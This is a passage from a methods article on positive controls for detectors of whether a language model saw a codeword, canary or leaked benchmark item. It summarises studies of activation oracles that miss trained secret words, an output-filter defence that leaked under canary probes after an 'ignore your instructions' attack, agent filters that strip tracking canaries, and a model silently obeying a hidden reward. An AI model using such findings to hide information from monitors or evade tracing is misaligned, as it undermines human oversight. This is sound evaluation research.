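| Book | 45% | 1% |
| Moon | 40% | 20% |

Comparing the percentages down each column is a better test than comparing them across a row, because each column uses the same word and a general preference for that word cancels out. The tool names "book" only 5 percentage points more often when it is the secret, but it names "moon" 19 points more often when that is the secret. Reading across the first row, the tool appears to have found "book" easily, with 45% against 1% for "moon".

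Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained the autoencoders to name secret words from activation differences, using six secrets for training and seven others for the final test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Most wrong-word rates stayed below 2%, so the improvement didn't come just from mentioning more of the possible secrets. However, the descriptions began to overuse "snow", which appeared in up to 12.6% of those for one of the other secrets. For Gemma-3-12B, the average rate of naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

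A test with many prompts may provide less evidence than it appears to. Before additional training, the autoencoders found the secrets most easily at tokens before the user's message, such as those in the system prompt. The activations there don't depend on the message, so readings from 20 different prompts all describe the same vector. A 100% hit rate across those prompts shows that the tool described this vector consistently, which is much weaker evidence than success with 20 different vectors.

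### Applying the test to words in the context

An unchanged model produces the same activations for the same text, apart from small rounding differences. An evaluator therefore can't run this test by adding the codeword in some runs and removing it in others, because that changes the text.

The evaluator could instead put two codewords in the minutes, "marigold" for the main gate and "lavender" for the annex. They would train one copy of the model to use the gate's codeword and another to use the annex's, with practice documents that contain other codewords. Both copies then read identical minutes. The evaluator first checks from their answers that they choose different words, then uses the tool to identify the word each copy has selected. A tool that only reconstructed the minutes would give the same answer for both. To check for a bias toward either word, the evaluator could swap the two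 codewords in half the sets of minutes.

Good results with trained secrets may not carry over to this test. Training can leave traces of a secret throughout a model's activations, even before the user has written anything. A codeword that appears once in the minutes can't affect earlier activations, and it may have only a small effect on later ones.

Even if the tool names the right word for each copy, the model may not be using the information the tool read. To test this, researchers can change the activation and see whether the model's answer changes. In the Jacobian lens study, researchers had Sonnet 4.5 silently choose a sport. The lens showed "soccer", and the model then gave that answer. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the substituted item into the model's five most probable answers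 in 88% of trials.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a verbalizer by editing its descriptions. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The intervention worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But because the edited description contained "mouse", the intervention might simply have made that word more likely.

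In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description to refer to a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting difference to the model's activations produced odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description captured information the model was using, because the edit didn't add a number for the model to copy.

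## Why a null result needs a positive control

Suppose a detector has passed its negative controls. It reports "marigold" when the minutes give it as the codeword, and it ignores lavender. The evaluator then runs it on a summary whose source documents nobody will release, and it reports nothing. This null result has three possible explanations:

- The documents did not contain the codeword sentence.
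- The documents contained it, but the software around the model dropped it before the model received it.
- The model received the sentence, and the detector missed it.

In the second case the null is correct for that run, because there was no context exposure. But we can't use it to draw conclusions about the documents, or about the next run, when a shorter prompt might allow the sentence to reach the model. The third case includes text that the model received and ignored, because a detector that relies on the model's answers can only detect text that affected them.

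### How much a null result reveals

Let h be the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the probability, before the test, that the codeword was in the context. The detector reports nothing in a share 1 − f of the runs without the codeword and a share 1 − h of the runs with it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of no exposure after a null is

(1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)]

If exposure was as likely as not beforehand, p and 1 − p cancel out. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the result depends almost entirely on the hit rate:

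- At a hit rate of 10%, it is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90), or about 52%.
- At a hit rate of 95%, it is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.05), or about 95%.

A null from the weaker detector barely raises the evaluator's probability of no exposure above 50%. Better negative controls would not help, because even with no false alarms that probability would be only 53%. The starting probability also matters. If exposure was 90% likely before the test, a null from the stronger detector leaves a 69% chance that there was none.

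Evaluators who test many runs usually want to know what share of them contained the target. If that share is e, the detector's reports are a mixture of hits and false alarms:

observed rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

Suppose the detector reports the codeword in 3% of runs and its false-alarm rate is 2%. If its hit rate is 12%, we estimate that the codeword was in 10% of the runs. If its hit rate is 92%, the estimate is 1.1%. Chance errors also have a larger effect at the lower hit rate, where a one-point change in the observed rate changes the estimate by 10 percentage points, compared with 1.1 at the higher hit rate.

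Hit rates differ this much in practice. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors of machine-written text on the same non-English texts. An open model caught 36.3% of the machine-written ones, and a commercial detector, Pangram 4, caught 70.8%. If each flagged 3% of a collection and neither raised false alarms, the true share would be about 8% for the open model and 4% for Pangram. Pangram's result also showed that the open model was missing texts another detector could catch, so its low hit rate was not just due to the texts containing little for any detector to find.

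### Three levels of positive control

A delivery control checks that planted text is still among the tokens the model receives after the system has retrieved, shortened or summarised its material. It doesn't involve the detector.

A detector control gives the model an obvious target, such as "The codeword is marigold" on the last line of the prompt, and checks that the detector reports it. If the detector misses the target, it is broken or unsuited to the model.

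A full-path control sends a realistic target through the whole system, from retrieval to scoring. The codeword sentence has the wording, position and surroundings that the evaluator expects in the real case. Only this control gives a hit rate that can be used in the formulas above. Running it last makes sense because, without the earlier controls, a failure could come from delivery, the detector or a target that is too faint.

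### Checking delivery

In a 2026 test, software inserted a marker string into conversations and long documents, shortened them in common ways and counted how often the string was still among the final tokens. Half of the 916,200 trials had no marker but were otherwise identical to the other half, and the software never found the marker in them. The test ran no language model, so every inserted marker that went missing was a delivery failure.

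| How the software shortened the text | Position of the string | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the beginning | Start | 21% |
| Dropped the beginning | End | 94% |
| Kept only recent messages | Start | 33% |
| Kept only recent messages | Middle | 55% |
| Dropped the end | System prompt | 97% |

When the software dropped the end of the text, it removed almost every string that had arrived in a tool result, so a test of an AI agent could lose the material it was about. The limits were 512 to 2,048 tokens, far below what current models accept, and higher limits would change the percentages. But any system that shortens its input will keep text in some positions more often than in others.

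The best way to check that the codeword reached the model is to log the final tokens sent to it, rather than the text the evaluator submitted. An evaluator who can't get that log can put a random string where the codeword would be and ask the model to repeat it. A correct answer shows that the string arrived, but a wrong one doesn't show that it was lost, because the model may have received the string and failed to find it.

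### Building a canary

Choi and colleagues made three kinds of canaries: 64 random hexadecimal digits, a string of 16 rare tokens, and a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west." A false statement looks more like ordinary text than a random string does, but a model could also produce one it was never shown.

They replaced one of the existing examples with the canary, so the number of examples stayed the same. In classification tasks, they paired the canary with a label that the model rarely gave by default, so that label in the output was evidence of the canary and not of the model's usual behavior.

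One probe question quoted the canary and asked the model to output 1 if it was in the system information and 0 if it wasn't. Another mentioned only an "incongruous string", and a third presented the canary as a new example to label. With the hexadecimal canary, the question that quoted it worked well on Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.1 but less well on Llama-3.3, where presenting it as a new example worked best. A positive control on one model therefore doesn't show that the same question will work on another.

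A weak question can make a leaking system look safe. In one defence that Choi and colleagues tested, GPT-5 checked each output for private information and replaced any leak with "None". They first attacked it by telling the model to ignore its instructions and release whatever private data it had. With this attack, they could detect whether the canary was present with close to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. When they used their own canary questions, the same defence leaked fully. Those questions asked only for a label that depended on the canary, so the output probably contained nothing the filter would flag as private. An evaluator who tried only the first attack would have reported a null result and concluded that the defence worked.

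A random string also has limits as a positive control. It stands out from the minutes far more than "marigold" does, so a detector that finds it may still miss an ordinary word. It may also be unsuitable for the tool being tested. The basic Jacobian lens shows only single-token words, so it would fail on 64 hexadecimal digits even if it could detect a codeword.

### Placing a canary

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, planted random identifiers in web pages so that the company hosting a model could find them in its logs and trace an agent to its owner. In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen 3.5-9B worked through 15 hacking exercises. Without a filter, every planted identifier that a server sent to the agent reached the model. They then added a second copy of Qwen as a filter between the web pages and the agent. They told one version of the filter to remove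 tracking identifiers and the other to look for canaries, and told both to keep anything functional.

| Location of the identifier | Cases without a filter | Reached the model: general filter | Reached the model: filter told about canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filename | 32 | 90% | 77% |
| Visible identifier | 40 | 87% | 70% |
| HTML comment | 58 | 58% | 70% |
| Hidden form field | 18 | 28% | 50% |
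| Metadata tag | 45 | 24% | 62% |

These percentages measure delivery, because the log search was an exact match and found whatever arrived. Chocron and colleagues explain that a filter can't change a filename without breaking a link, whereas a metadata tag called "csrf-token" is obviously a tracking identifier. With so few cases, small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between filenames and metadata under the general filter is large.

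Suppose an evaluator plants identifiers in filenames and the test detects 90% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and even prior odds, a null result would then seem to give a 91% chance that a page contained no identifier. But if the real identifier would have been in a metadata tag, where the test detects only 24% of identifiers, the correct chance is 56%.

Exact strings are also useless if the system rewords its input. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues used properties of the content as markers, such as a writing habit or the purpose of a web page. They planted five writing patterns in each marked conversation and counted a match if a classifier found at least three. This method caught 96.4% of the marked conversations and falsely flagged 1.5% of the unmarked ones. After another model rephrased the messages, it caught 83.1%. In the experiments on web pages and hacking exercises,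 the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones. They ran no length-matched controls there, and they note that the extra text may have contributed to the hit rates.

### From a blatant target to a realistic one

A detector's hit rate can rise steeply as the target becomes more obvious. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) measured this for a statistical test of whether a defence makes an AI agent safer. The researchers planted defence effects of known size in results from an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and ran the test 2,000 times at each size.

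| Planted effect (points) | Test reported an effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 27.6% |
| 3 | 65.0% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 100% |

A positive control with a 10-point effect would have suggested that the test never misses, although it missed nine out of ten 1-point effects. In the codeword test, the evaluator can similarly make the codeword harder to find in steps, stating it on the last line of the prompt, then in the middle of one set of minutes, then in a subordinate clause in the longest set. The evaluator needs the hit rate for the faintest version they want to rule out.

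A positive control borrowed from a different experiment may not show that a method can detect the effect being tested. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asked whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The prompts said that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations seldom mentioned the expert. One method looked for the responsible components inside the model. Its positive control found that 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of a cue's effect on the answer. However, that control used a different kind of cue, and the explanations carried a much weaker signal than the answers did. The control shows that the method can find a large effect, and Eftekharizadeh claims no more than that.

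*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* came closer to a full-path control. The researchers altered models' activations and tested whether the models could report the change. A simple probe could still detect the alteration at every later layer they tested, including the last layers before the answer, so a missing report did not mean that the signal had been lost by then. To check that their scoring would credit a real report, they also used the same pipeline to test a model trained to report such changes. The scoring might still miss reports from a model without that training if they are fainter or worded differently.

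### Null results caused by scoring

A detector's output can contain the right information and still produce a null result because of how the evaluator converts it into a yes or no. Bauer and colleagues found this with an Activation Oracle that had to judge whether a model was being sycophantic, or telling the user what they wanted to hear. The oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question, but the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" still separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases, with an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues conclude that this bias toward "No" largely explains the near-chance results Jakkli and colleagues had reported on such tasks.

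AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the target scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose an oracle gives these scores in eight runs of the codeword test, where each score is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No":

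| Runs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Codeword present | −0.5, −1, −2, −4 |
| Codeword absent | −1.5, −3, −5, −6 |

Every score is below zero, so the oracle always answers "No" and is right in four of eight runs. A run from the first row can be paired with one from the second in 16 ways, and the run with the codeword scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. If the evaluator moves the threshold from 0 to −2.5, the oracle reports the codeword in three of the four runs that contain it and in one of the four that don't.

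A high AUC shows that a better threshold exists, but it doesn't make a null result from the old threshold informative. At a threshold of zero, this oracle has a hit rate of zero, so its failure to report something is not evidence that the model wasn't shown it. The evaluator has to choose a new threshold on one set of control runs and measure the hit rate on another, because a threshold looks better than it is on the runs used to choose it.

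A tool can also produce a false null because it receives too little input. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it read the full text and answered the same question.

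Filters that reduce false alarms usually reduce hits too. In a task where the oracle had to name a secret word, its unfiltered answers were correct 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept only items where at least 80% of the answers agreed. That left 19.4% of the items, of which 94.3% were correct, so the oracle now named the right word for only about 18% of all items. A positive control run without the filter would give a hit rate more than twice as high as one run with it.

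Even a word search can fail because the output ends too soon. Eftekharizadeh searched 8,464 explanations for mentions of the expert, then checked those with no matches and found eight mentions the search had missed. In seven of them, the 48-token limit had cut off the explanation just before the word for the expert. Eight misses hardly affect the overall rates, but the same limit could remove most of the hits in a test where the model tends to mention the codeword late.

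### A null result with no positive control

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, planned an experiment in detail but included no positive control. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, turned short statements of psychological theories into programs, each a set of equations. The statements came either as connected prose or as labelled instructions, and Panossian measured whether the labels made the two models' programs respond more alike. Zero on this measure means no difference between the formats, and the plan required at least 0.15. When the test changed one input at a time, the result was 0.031 under one analysis (p = 0.40) and −0.038 under another (p = 0.85).

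Panossian ruled out two technical causes of this null result: divisions by numbers close to zero, and a general failure of the programs to respond to the relevant inputs. But Panossian acknowledges that, without a positive control, there is "no measured floor on what this instrument could have found". A change of format often had little to alter, because between 68% and 96% of the recorded responses for each output were exactly zero.

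The measure can move, since it reached 0.517 under one analysis, though only 0.069 under the other, in a separate test that changed two inputs at once. But that doesn't show how small an effect the one-input test would have detected. Panossian could have found out by editing pairs of programs to make them more alike by known amounts and running them through the same analysis. Without such a check, we can't tell whether the format makes no difference or the measure is too insensitive to detect one.

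### Wording a null result

Before collecting any data, Panossian set the wording allowed for each outcome. If a valid run missed its criteria, the paper could say only that the hypothesis "was not supported" under the conditions of the study, and had to report every failed criterion and the estimates. Eftekharizadeh adopts a similar rule, under which a failed test supports only "not established", and only for the intervention, location, outcome measure and strength tested. A separate category for cases the detector can't judge also helps. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), a study of training exposure, labels such cases "no signal", separate from "flagged" and "clean".

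In the codeword test, the permitted wording depends on which positive controls the detector has passed.

| Positive controls passed | What the evaluator can say after a null |
|---|---|
| None | The detector did not report "marigold". |
| Delivery | A codeword sentence in that position would have reached the model. The detector did not report one. |
| Delivery and a blatant target | The detector found no codeword stated as plainly as the one in the control. |
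| Full path, with a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate | A codeword sentence like those in the control was probably absent. If its presence was as likely as not beforehand, the chance that it was absent is now about 95%. |

If a log shows that the sentence was in the context, a null result can only bear on whether the model took it in. The positive control then has to consist of runs in which the model demonstrably used the codeword, for example to choose the right gate, and not just runs that contained the word.

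## When the positive control passes and the null is still misleading

A positive control measures how often a detector finds the exposures that the evaluator planted. If the real exposure took a different form, the detector may find it much less often, and the control won't reveal this. Suppose the evaluator plants "The codeword is marigold" and the detector reports it 95% of the time. The real exposure might have been in meeting minutes explaining that the gate opens to the name of the orange flower by the path. A null result is then much weaker evidence that the model wasn't shown the codeword than it would be if the 95% hit rate applied to those minutes.

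### An audit that found nothing

CleanScore, a method developed by Opoku and Banahene, looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions in training. It compares each published question with two new versions that change the wording but keep the facts, the numbers and the answer. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and for each question

D = (score on the published wording) − (average score on the two rewrites)

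The public-form advantage is the average of D over all the questions. It should be positive if the model has learned the published wording. It could also be positive if the rewrites are slightly harder, so as a negative control Opoku and Banahene wrote 100 questions that had never been public and rewrote them in the same way.

As a positive control, they first trained two small models on arithmetic exercises, with and without the published wording of 60 of the 120 test questions. Adding these questions raised the advantage by 2.0 percentage points in one model (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4) and by 4.3 points in the other, but the second model's results varied so much between training runs that the true effect could have been zero. These results met the condition they had set for going ahead.

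They then audited five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. The ten estimates ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none differed clearly from zero. A length limit had cut off many of the maths answers. Raising the limit increased Qwen2.5-7B's score from 71% to 93%, but the audit still found no sign of exposure in any model.

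Opoku and Banahene also simulated how large an advantage the audit could detect. They took the real results and changed the outcomes on some questions so that the model got only the published version right. When this gave the published wording a 10-point advantage, the audit's main confidence interval excluded zero in at least 95% of simulations. This suggests that the null results are informative, but only if exposure helps a model solely with the exact wording it has seen, as the simulation assumed.

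### Leaking the questions on purpose

To see what a real leak does, they put 100 of the 200 GSM8K questions, in their published wording, into the training data of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model four times with different random seeds. The training also changed accuracy on questions they hadn't leaked, so they measured the effect of the leak as

(change in accuracy on leaked questions) − (change in accuracy on unleaked questions)

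They calculated this for the leaked wording and again for the rewrites, which the models never saw in training. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewrites | Difference, which the audit measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
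| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, 76% of the gain carried over to the rewrites, probably because the models had learned something about the solutions or the answers, which the rewrites preserve. The audit subtracts one score from the other, which removes this part of the gain and leaves only about 6 of the 25 points. For StableLM, the difference had the wrong sign.

The 76% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%, so the audit might miss anywhere from half the effect to all of it. The models also responded very differently. SmolLM2's gain on the rewrites could be zero. OLMo lost 34 points on the unleaked questions in its first run, so much of its apparent gain came from avoiding that loss on the leaked questions. All four models are small, and the leak was far more concentrated than when a question happens to appear on a web page.

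The effect of the leak was too small for the audit to detect, even in a model known to be contaminated. Opoku and Banahene audited the first contaminated Qwen model on all 200 questions, half of which had been leaked. Its estimate was 3.3 points higher than before the leak, but the smallest effect the audit could detect for that model was 5.7 points.

This also changes how to read the original null results. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the audit put the upper limit of the public-form advantage at about 5 points. If the audit detects only 24% of a leak's effect, a total gain of about 22 points would still fit that result. If the true share is zero, the audit sets no limit on the total gain.

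### A leak that failed and a leak the audit missed

The ARC audit instead gave the model each question without the options, calculated how probable the text of each option was as a continuation, and took the most probable option as the model's answer.

For a positive control, Opoku and Banahene first trained StableLM-2-1.6B on 100 of the questions with their options and a final line such as "Answer: A." Accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points, while accuracy on the others rose by 4. The model had learned to favor the first option listed, choosing it for 68% of the questions it was trained on and 19% of the others. Training had apparently worked, since the model's prediction error on the training text fell from 1.01 to 0.16. But the scoring compared the texts of the options, so learning the correct letter didn't help.

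They had decided in advance to count the leak as planted only if it raised accuracy on the leaked wording by at least 5 points relative to the unleaked questions. Without this check, they might have concluded that leaked questions do not help a model on this benchmark.

In the second attempt, each training record contained the question followed by the text of the correct option. This raised accuracy by 49 points on the published wording and 51 points on the rewrites, relative to the unleaked questions. The model now correctly answered all 100 leaked questions and 98% of the rewrites. The audit's estimate was −2 points. The rewrites had changed the question but kept the four options word for word, so the memorised answer was equally useful in both versions.

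Their original plan ruled out further ARC experiments after the first, and they disclose that they broke this rule. Their explanation of the failure is still convincing, because changing only the training record moved the measured effect from −22 to +49 points. A training run without a leak produced differences of at most 2 points, so the gain didn't come from the training procedure.

Rewording the options as well as the question would have made the audit more sensitive, but it would still have missed part of the leak's effect. Over four runs, the leak raised accuracy by an average of 48 points on the leaked wording and by about 20 points on versions with new question text and new options. An audit that compared the two would have detected about 28 of the 48 points.

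### What carries over to text in the context

These experiments concern training, so their percentages don't apply to text in a model's context, but the problem with the comparison does. Suppose an evaluator compares a model's answers to questions that quote the minutes with its answers to questions that paraphrase them, to infer whether the model received the minutes. A model with the minutes in its context can probably answer both, so the difference would be close to zero. Asking the same question with and without the minutes avoids this problem.

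A leak planted in the context can also fail, as the ARC leak did. An evaluator might plant the sentence "The answer to question 4 is B" and then shuffle the options before asking question 4. The model could take in the sentence and still not benefit from it. Before relying on such a control, the evaluator needs to check that the planted text raises the score on its target question.

### An oracle that misses one particular word

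A control can have the right form and still mislead because it uses a different word. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without saying it. They then trained a separate Activation Oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations, on the activations of each copy. The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy became worse at finding that word.

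| The oracle's training activations came from | Named the secret exactly | Named the secret or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Training an oracle on a copy with a different secret lowered exact recovery by 23 points, and recovery fell by another 36 points when the secret was the same. These results come from copies trained only on the hinting game. Copies trained to refuse questions about their secret were harder for every oracle to read, and the oracles differed less on them.

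The oracle did receive the information. A simple classifier could identify the secret from the oracle's internal activations far more often than chance, although it might have recognised the copy rather than the word. The oracle's additional training takes the form of a separate adjustment to each layer, which allowed a stronger test. When Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the adjustments in six of the middle layers, the probability of the right word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3 for all five oracles. The training had apparently made the oracles less able to put the word into their answers. The study doesn't establish why, but the oracles may have learned to ignore traces of the secret because these were present throughout the training activations, whatever the correct answer was.

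The oracle's confidence did not indicate that the null was misleading. In one test with uninformative text, the oracle trained on the "moon" copy gave its first choice an average probability of 85% and gave "moon" almost none. The oracle trained on the original model gave its first choice 76% and "moon" 31%.

Bersia and Gaintseva also made a copy with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and tested the oracles on the same activations. The table shows the average probability each oracle gave to the two words while the copy was giving hints.

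| The oracle's training activations came from | "Leaf" | "Moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| The "leaf" copy | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| The "moon" copy | 6.9% | 14.3% |

"Moon" was easier than "leaf" for all three oracles, so the oracles have to be compared on one word at a time. Compared with the original oracle, the "leaf" oracle's probability was about a quarter lower for "moon" and more than 80% lower for "leaf". A positive control with "moon" would have shown that the oracle still worked fairly well and missed the much larger drop on "leaf".

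This would affect how the evaluator interprets a null result. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 2% and the prior probability of exposure is 50%. If the evaluator uses the 71% hit rate from a control with a different secret, the probability of no exposure after a null would be 77%. With the 35% hit rate for the oracle's own secret, it would be only 60%.

An evaluator looking for an unknown secret can't plant that secret as a control. They can use an oracle trained on the original model, or rehearse the entire procedure by giving a copy a known secret, training an oracle on that copy and testing whether the oracle finds the secret. A codeword in one set of minutes probably wouldn't cause this fault, but a system prompt in every example used to train the oracle might, though Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test the system prompt case.

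### Too few observations

A null result can also mislead when the test has too little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Power depends on both the number of observations and the quality of the detector.

Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, give an example from research on sound and emotion. They tested whether electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG) from 31 people listening to short musical excerpts could predict each person's own ratings. As a positive control, they tried to predict the order of the excerpts from the same recordings. This should be possible because the electrodes and the listener's alertness change during a session, and it worked for 29 of the 31 people. In the main analysis, 9 of 248 tests were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance.

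Each person rated only about 30 excerpts. Zhang and Yao generated artificial data with associations of known strength and ran it through the same analysis. With 30 observations, the analysis detected a correlation of 0.40 in only 10–13% of cases, not far above the 5% expected when there is no association. Detecting it 80% of the time would have required 314 observations per person, and detecting a correlation of 0.20 that often would have required 1,364. The positive control passed because the drift during a session was much easier to detect.

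Better data cleaning, which removed the effects of eye movements, increased the number of people who passed the positive control from 26 to 29, but it could not supply the missing observations. Zhang and Yao therefore do not use the null result to draw conclusions about associations of a plausible size, and they recommend reporting a power calculation alongside positive controls.

The same problem can occur in the codeword test. Suppose the detector reports "marigold" in 10% of runs without the codeword and 95% of runs with an obvious one. Twenty runs of each kind are enough to show that difference. But if a passing mention raises the rate only from 10% to 20%, the evaluator would need about 200 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% level.

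*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested a method that searches for patterns in a language model's errors. The method recovered some very large patterns, but the true difference had to reach 36 to 47 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, before the method confirmed a planted pattern in about 80% of simulations.

Simulated effects can differ from real ones in other ways. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tested a method that looks for leaked benchmark questions in a model's activations. In simulations, the method had 80% power to detect signals of one to two accuracy points. Braun then applied it to models whose training data contained a random part of a benchmark, repeated 7 or 50 times. None of the four tests supported a finding of contamination. One initially gave p = 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after Braun accounted for uncertainty in the baseline. That test was also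 on the questions repeated 7 times, which should have been harder to detect than those repeated 50 times.

Braun argues that a null result at one level of exposure is not evidence about any other level. A report should therefore give the smallest number of repetitions that the method can detect with 80% power. Braun has not yet measured this number for the new method, because that requires training models with different amounts of leaked text.

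### Rejecting the null cases is not enough

A detector can also pass its negative controls without supporting the evaluator's claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler components called features. The researchers labelled a feature with a word if that word was more than four times as common as usual when the feature was active. This test rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features they tried.

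They then tested whether the labelled features had the effects their labels implied. They removed each feature from the model's activations and checked whether predictions of the labelled word got worse by more than other predictions did. This happened for 45% of the 405 features they could evaluate, and for 0.5% of comparison features that were about as active but had different labels. The labels were informative, but rejecting every meaningless feature did not guarantee that the accepted ones had the effects their labels implied.

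The removal test needed its own positive control, so the researchers removed directions in the activations that should have strongly affected the chosen word. In two of the four setups, removing them often had the wrong effect, so the control could not validate the test. In the other two, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the labels. When the researchers also counted features that had the expected effect when switched on, the share of labels supported across all four setups rose from 45% to 70%. So some of the features that failed the removal test did have a relevant effect that the test missed.

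The same applies in the codeword test when an evaluator changes an activation to see whether the model was using "marigold". If the answer doesn't change, the evaluator needs a positive control for the activation change too before concluding that the model wasn't using the word.

### Matching the control to the exposure

A useful positive control resembles the suspected exposure in form, strength and item, and is scored the same way. The table gives examples of controls that could pass even though the detector would miss a real exposure.

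| What to match | Positive control | Real case the detector could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The minutes state "The codeword is marigold." | The minutes describe the flower without naming it. |
| Strength | All five sets of minutes repeat the codeword. | One set mentions it once. |
| Item | The codeword is "lavender". | The codeword is "marigold", which the detector's training has made it less likely to report. |
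| Scoring path | The evaluator searches a free answer for the word. | The evaluator counts only a letter chosen from a list. |

The scoring path includes the rule for deciding what counts as a finding. In the CleanScore audit, the main confidence interval detected a 10-point advantage in 96% of simulated GSM8K audits. However, Opoku and Banahene had agreed to claim exposure only if the advantage also exceeded what the difficulty of the rewrites might explain. This full rule detected the same advantage in only 5% of audits. Its false-alarm rate was at most 0.4%, but a null result under it is still weak evidence. If the probability of a 10-point advantage was 50% beforehand, a null raises the probability of no advantage only from 50% to about 51%.

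Evaluators often don't know what form the real exposure would take, so they need to plant several forms and report a hit rate for each. Braun plans separate tests for exact copies of a question, copies in the benchmark's format with the answer included, paraphrases, and the documents the questions came from. An average could hide a serious weakness. If a detector finds 95% of codewords stated outright and 20% of those only described, the average of the two rates is 57.5%. A null result from this detector would be good evidence that the minutes did not state the codeword outright, but very weak evidence that they did not describe it.

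## A complete set of controls worked through with numbers

Suppose an operator's assistant has summarised the minutes of 60 committees, and someone alleges that the minutes gave the assistant a codeword, "marigold". The evaluator can add a question to each of the 60 runs but can't see the minutes. The counts in this example are invented.

The claim is that the minutes gave "marigold" as the codeword, so a passing mention of marigolds would not support it. The detector is a question: "Do the minutes give a codeword? If so, is it marigold, lavender or another word? Answer with one word, or 'none'." A program searches each reply for "marigold" and "lavender".

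For the controls, the evaluator collects 60 other sets of minutes of similar length and style, and checks that neither flower appears in them. Each set gets its own wording of the question, which it keeps in every condition, so the 60 prompts still differ when the evaluator removes the minutes. The evaluator runs the conditions in this order:

1. **Obvious target.** The last line of the minutes says "The codeword is marigold."
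2. **Empty context.** There are no minutes, only the question and the usual template.
3. **Distractor alone.** A clause in the middle of the minutes gives "lavender" as the codeword.
4. **Target with distractor.** The same clause gives "marigold", and an equally prominent one says that the new boat is called Lavender.
5. **Realistic target.** The clause gives "marigold", and lavender doesn't appear.
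6. **The case under investigation.** The evaluator doesn't know what the minutes contain.

The evaluator runs the obvious target first, because a detector that misses it isn't worth testing further, and runs the case last, so that its result can't influence how they judge the controls.

### Five detectors in six conditions

The table shows what five idealised detectors would report. The results for the case are based on the assumption that the minutes mention marigolds in passing but give no codeword.

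| Condition | Repeats the minutes | Repeats the question | Always says "marigold" | Never reports anything | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious target | marigold | both | marigold | nothing | marigold |
| Empty context | nothing | both | marigold | nothing | nothing |
| Distractor alone | lavender | both | marigold | nothing | lavender |
| Target with distractor | both | both | marigold | nothing | marigold |
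| Realistic target | marigold | both | marigold | nothing | marigold |
| Case | marigold | both | marigold | nothing | nothing |

No row has five different entries, so no single control can tell all five detectors apart. For example, with the distractor alone, a detector that repeats the minutes gives the same report as a sound one. But no two columns are the same, so the full set of controls distinguishes all five.

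The two distractor controls would be enough to sort these idealised detectors, but real detectors miss some targets and combine several faults, so the evaluator needs the other controls too.

### Testing the scoring on a dummy model

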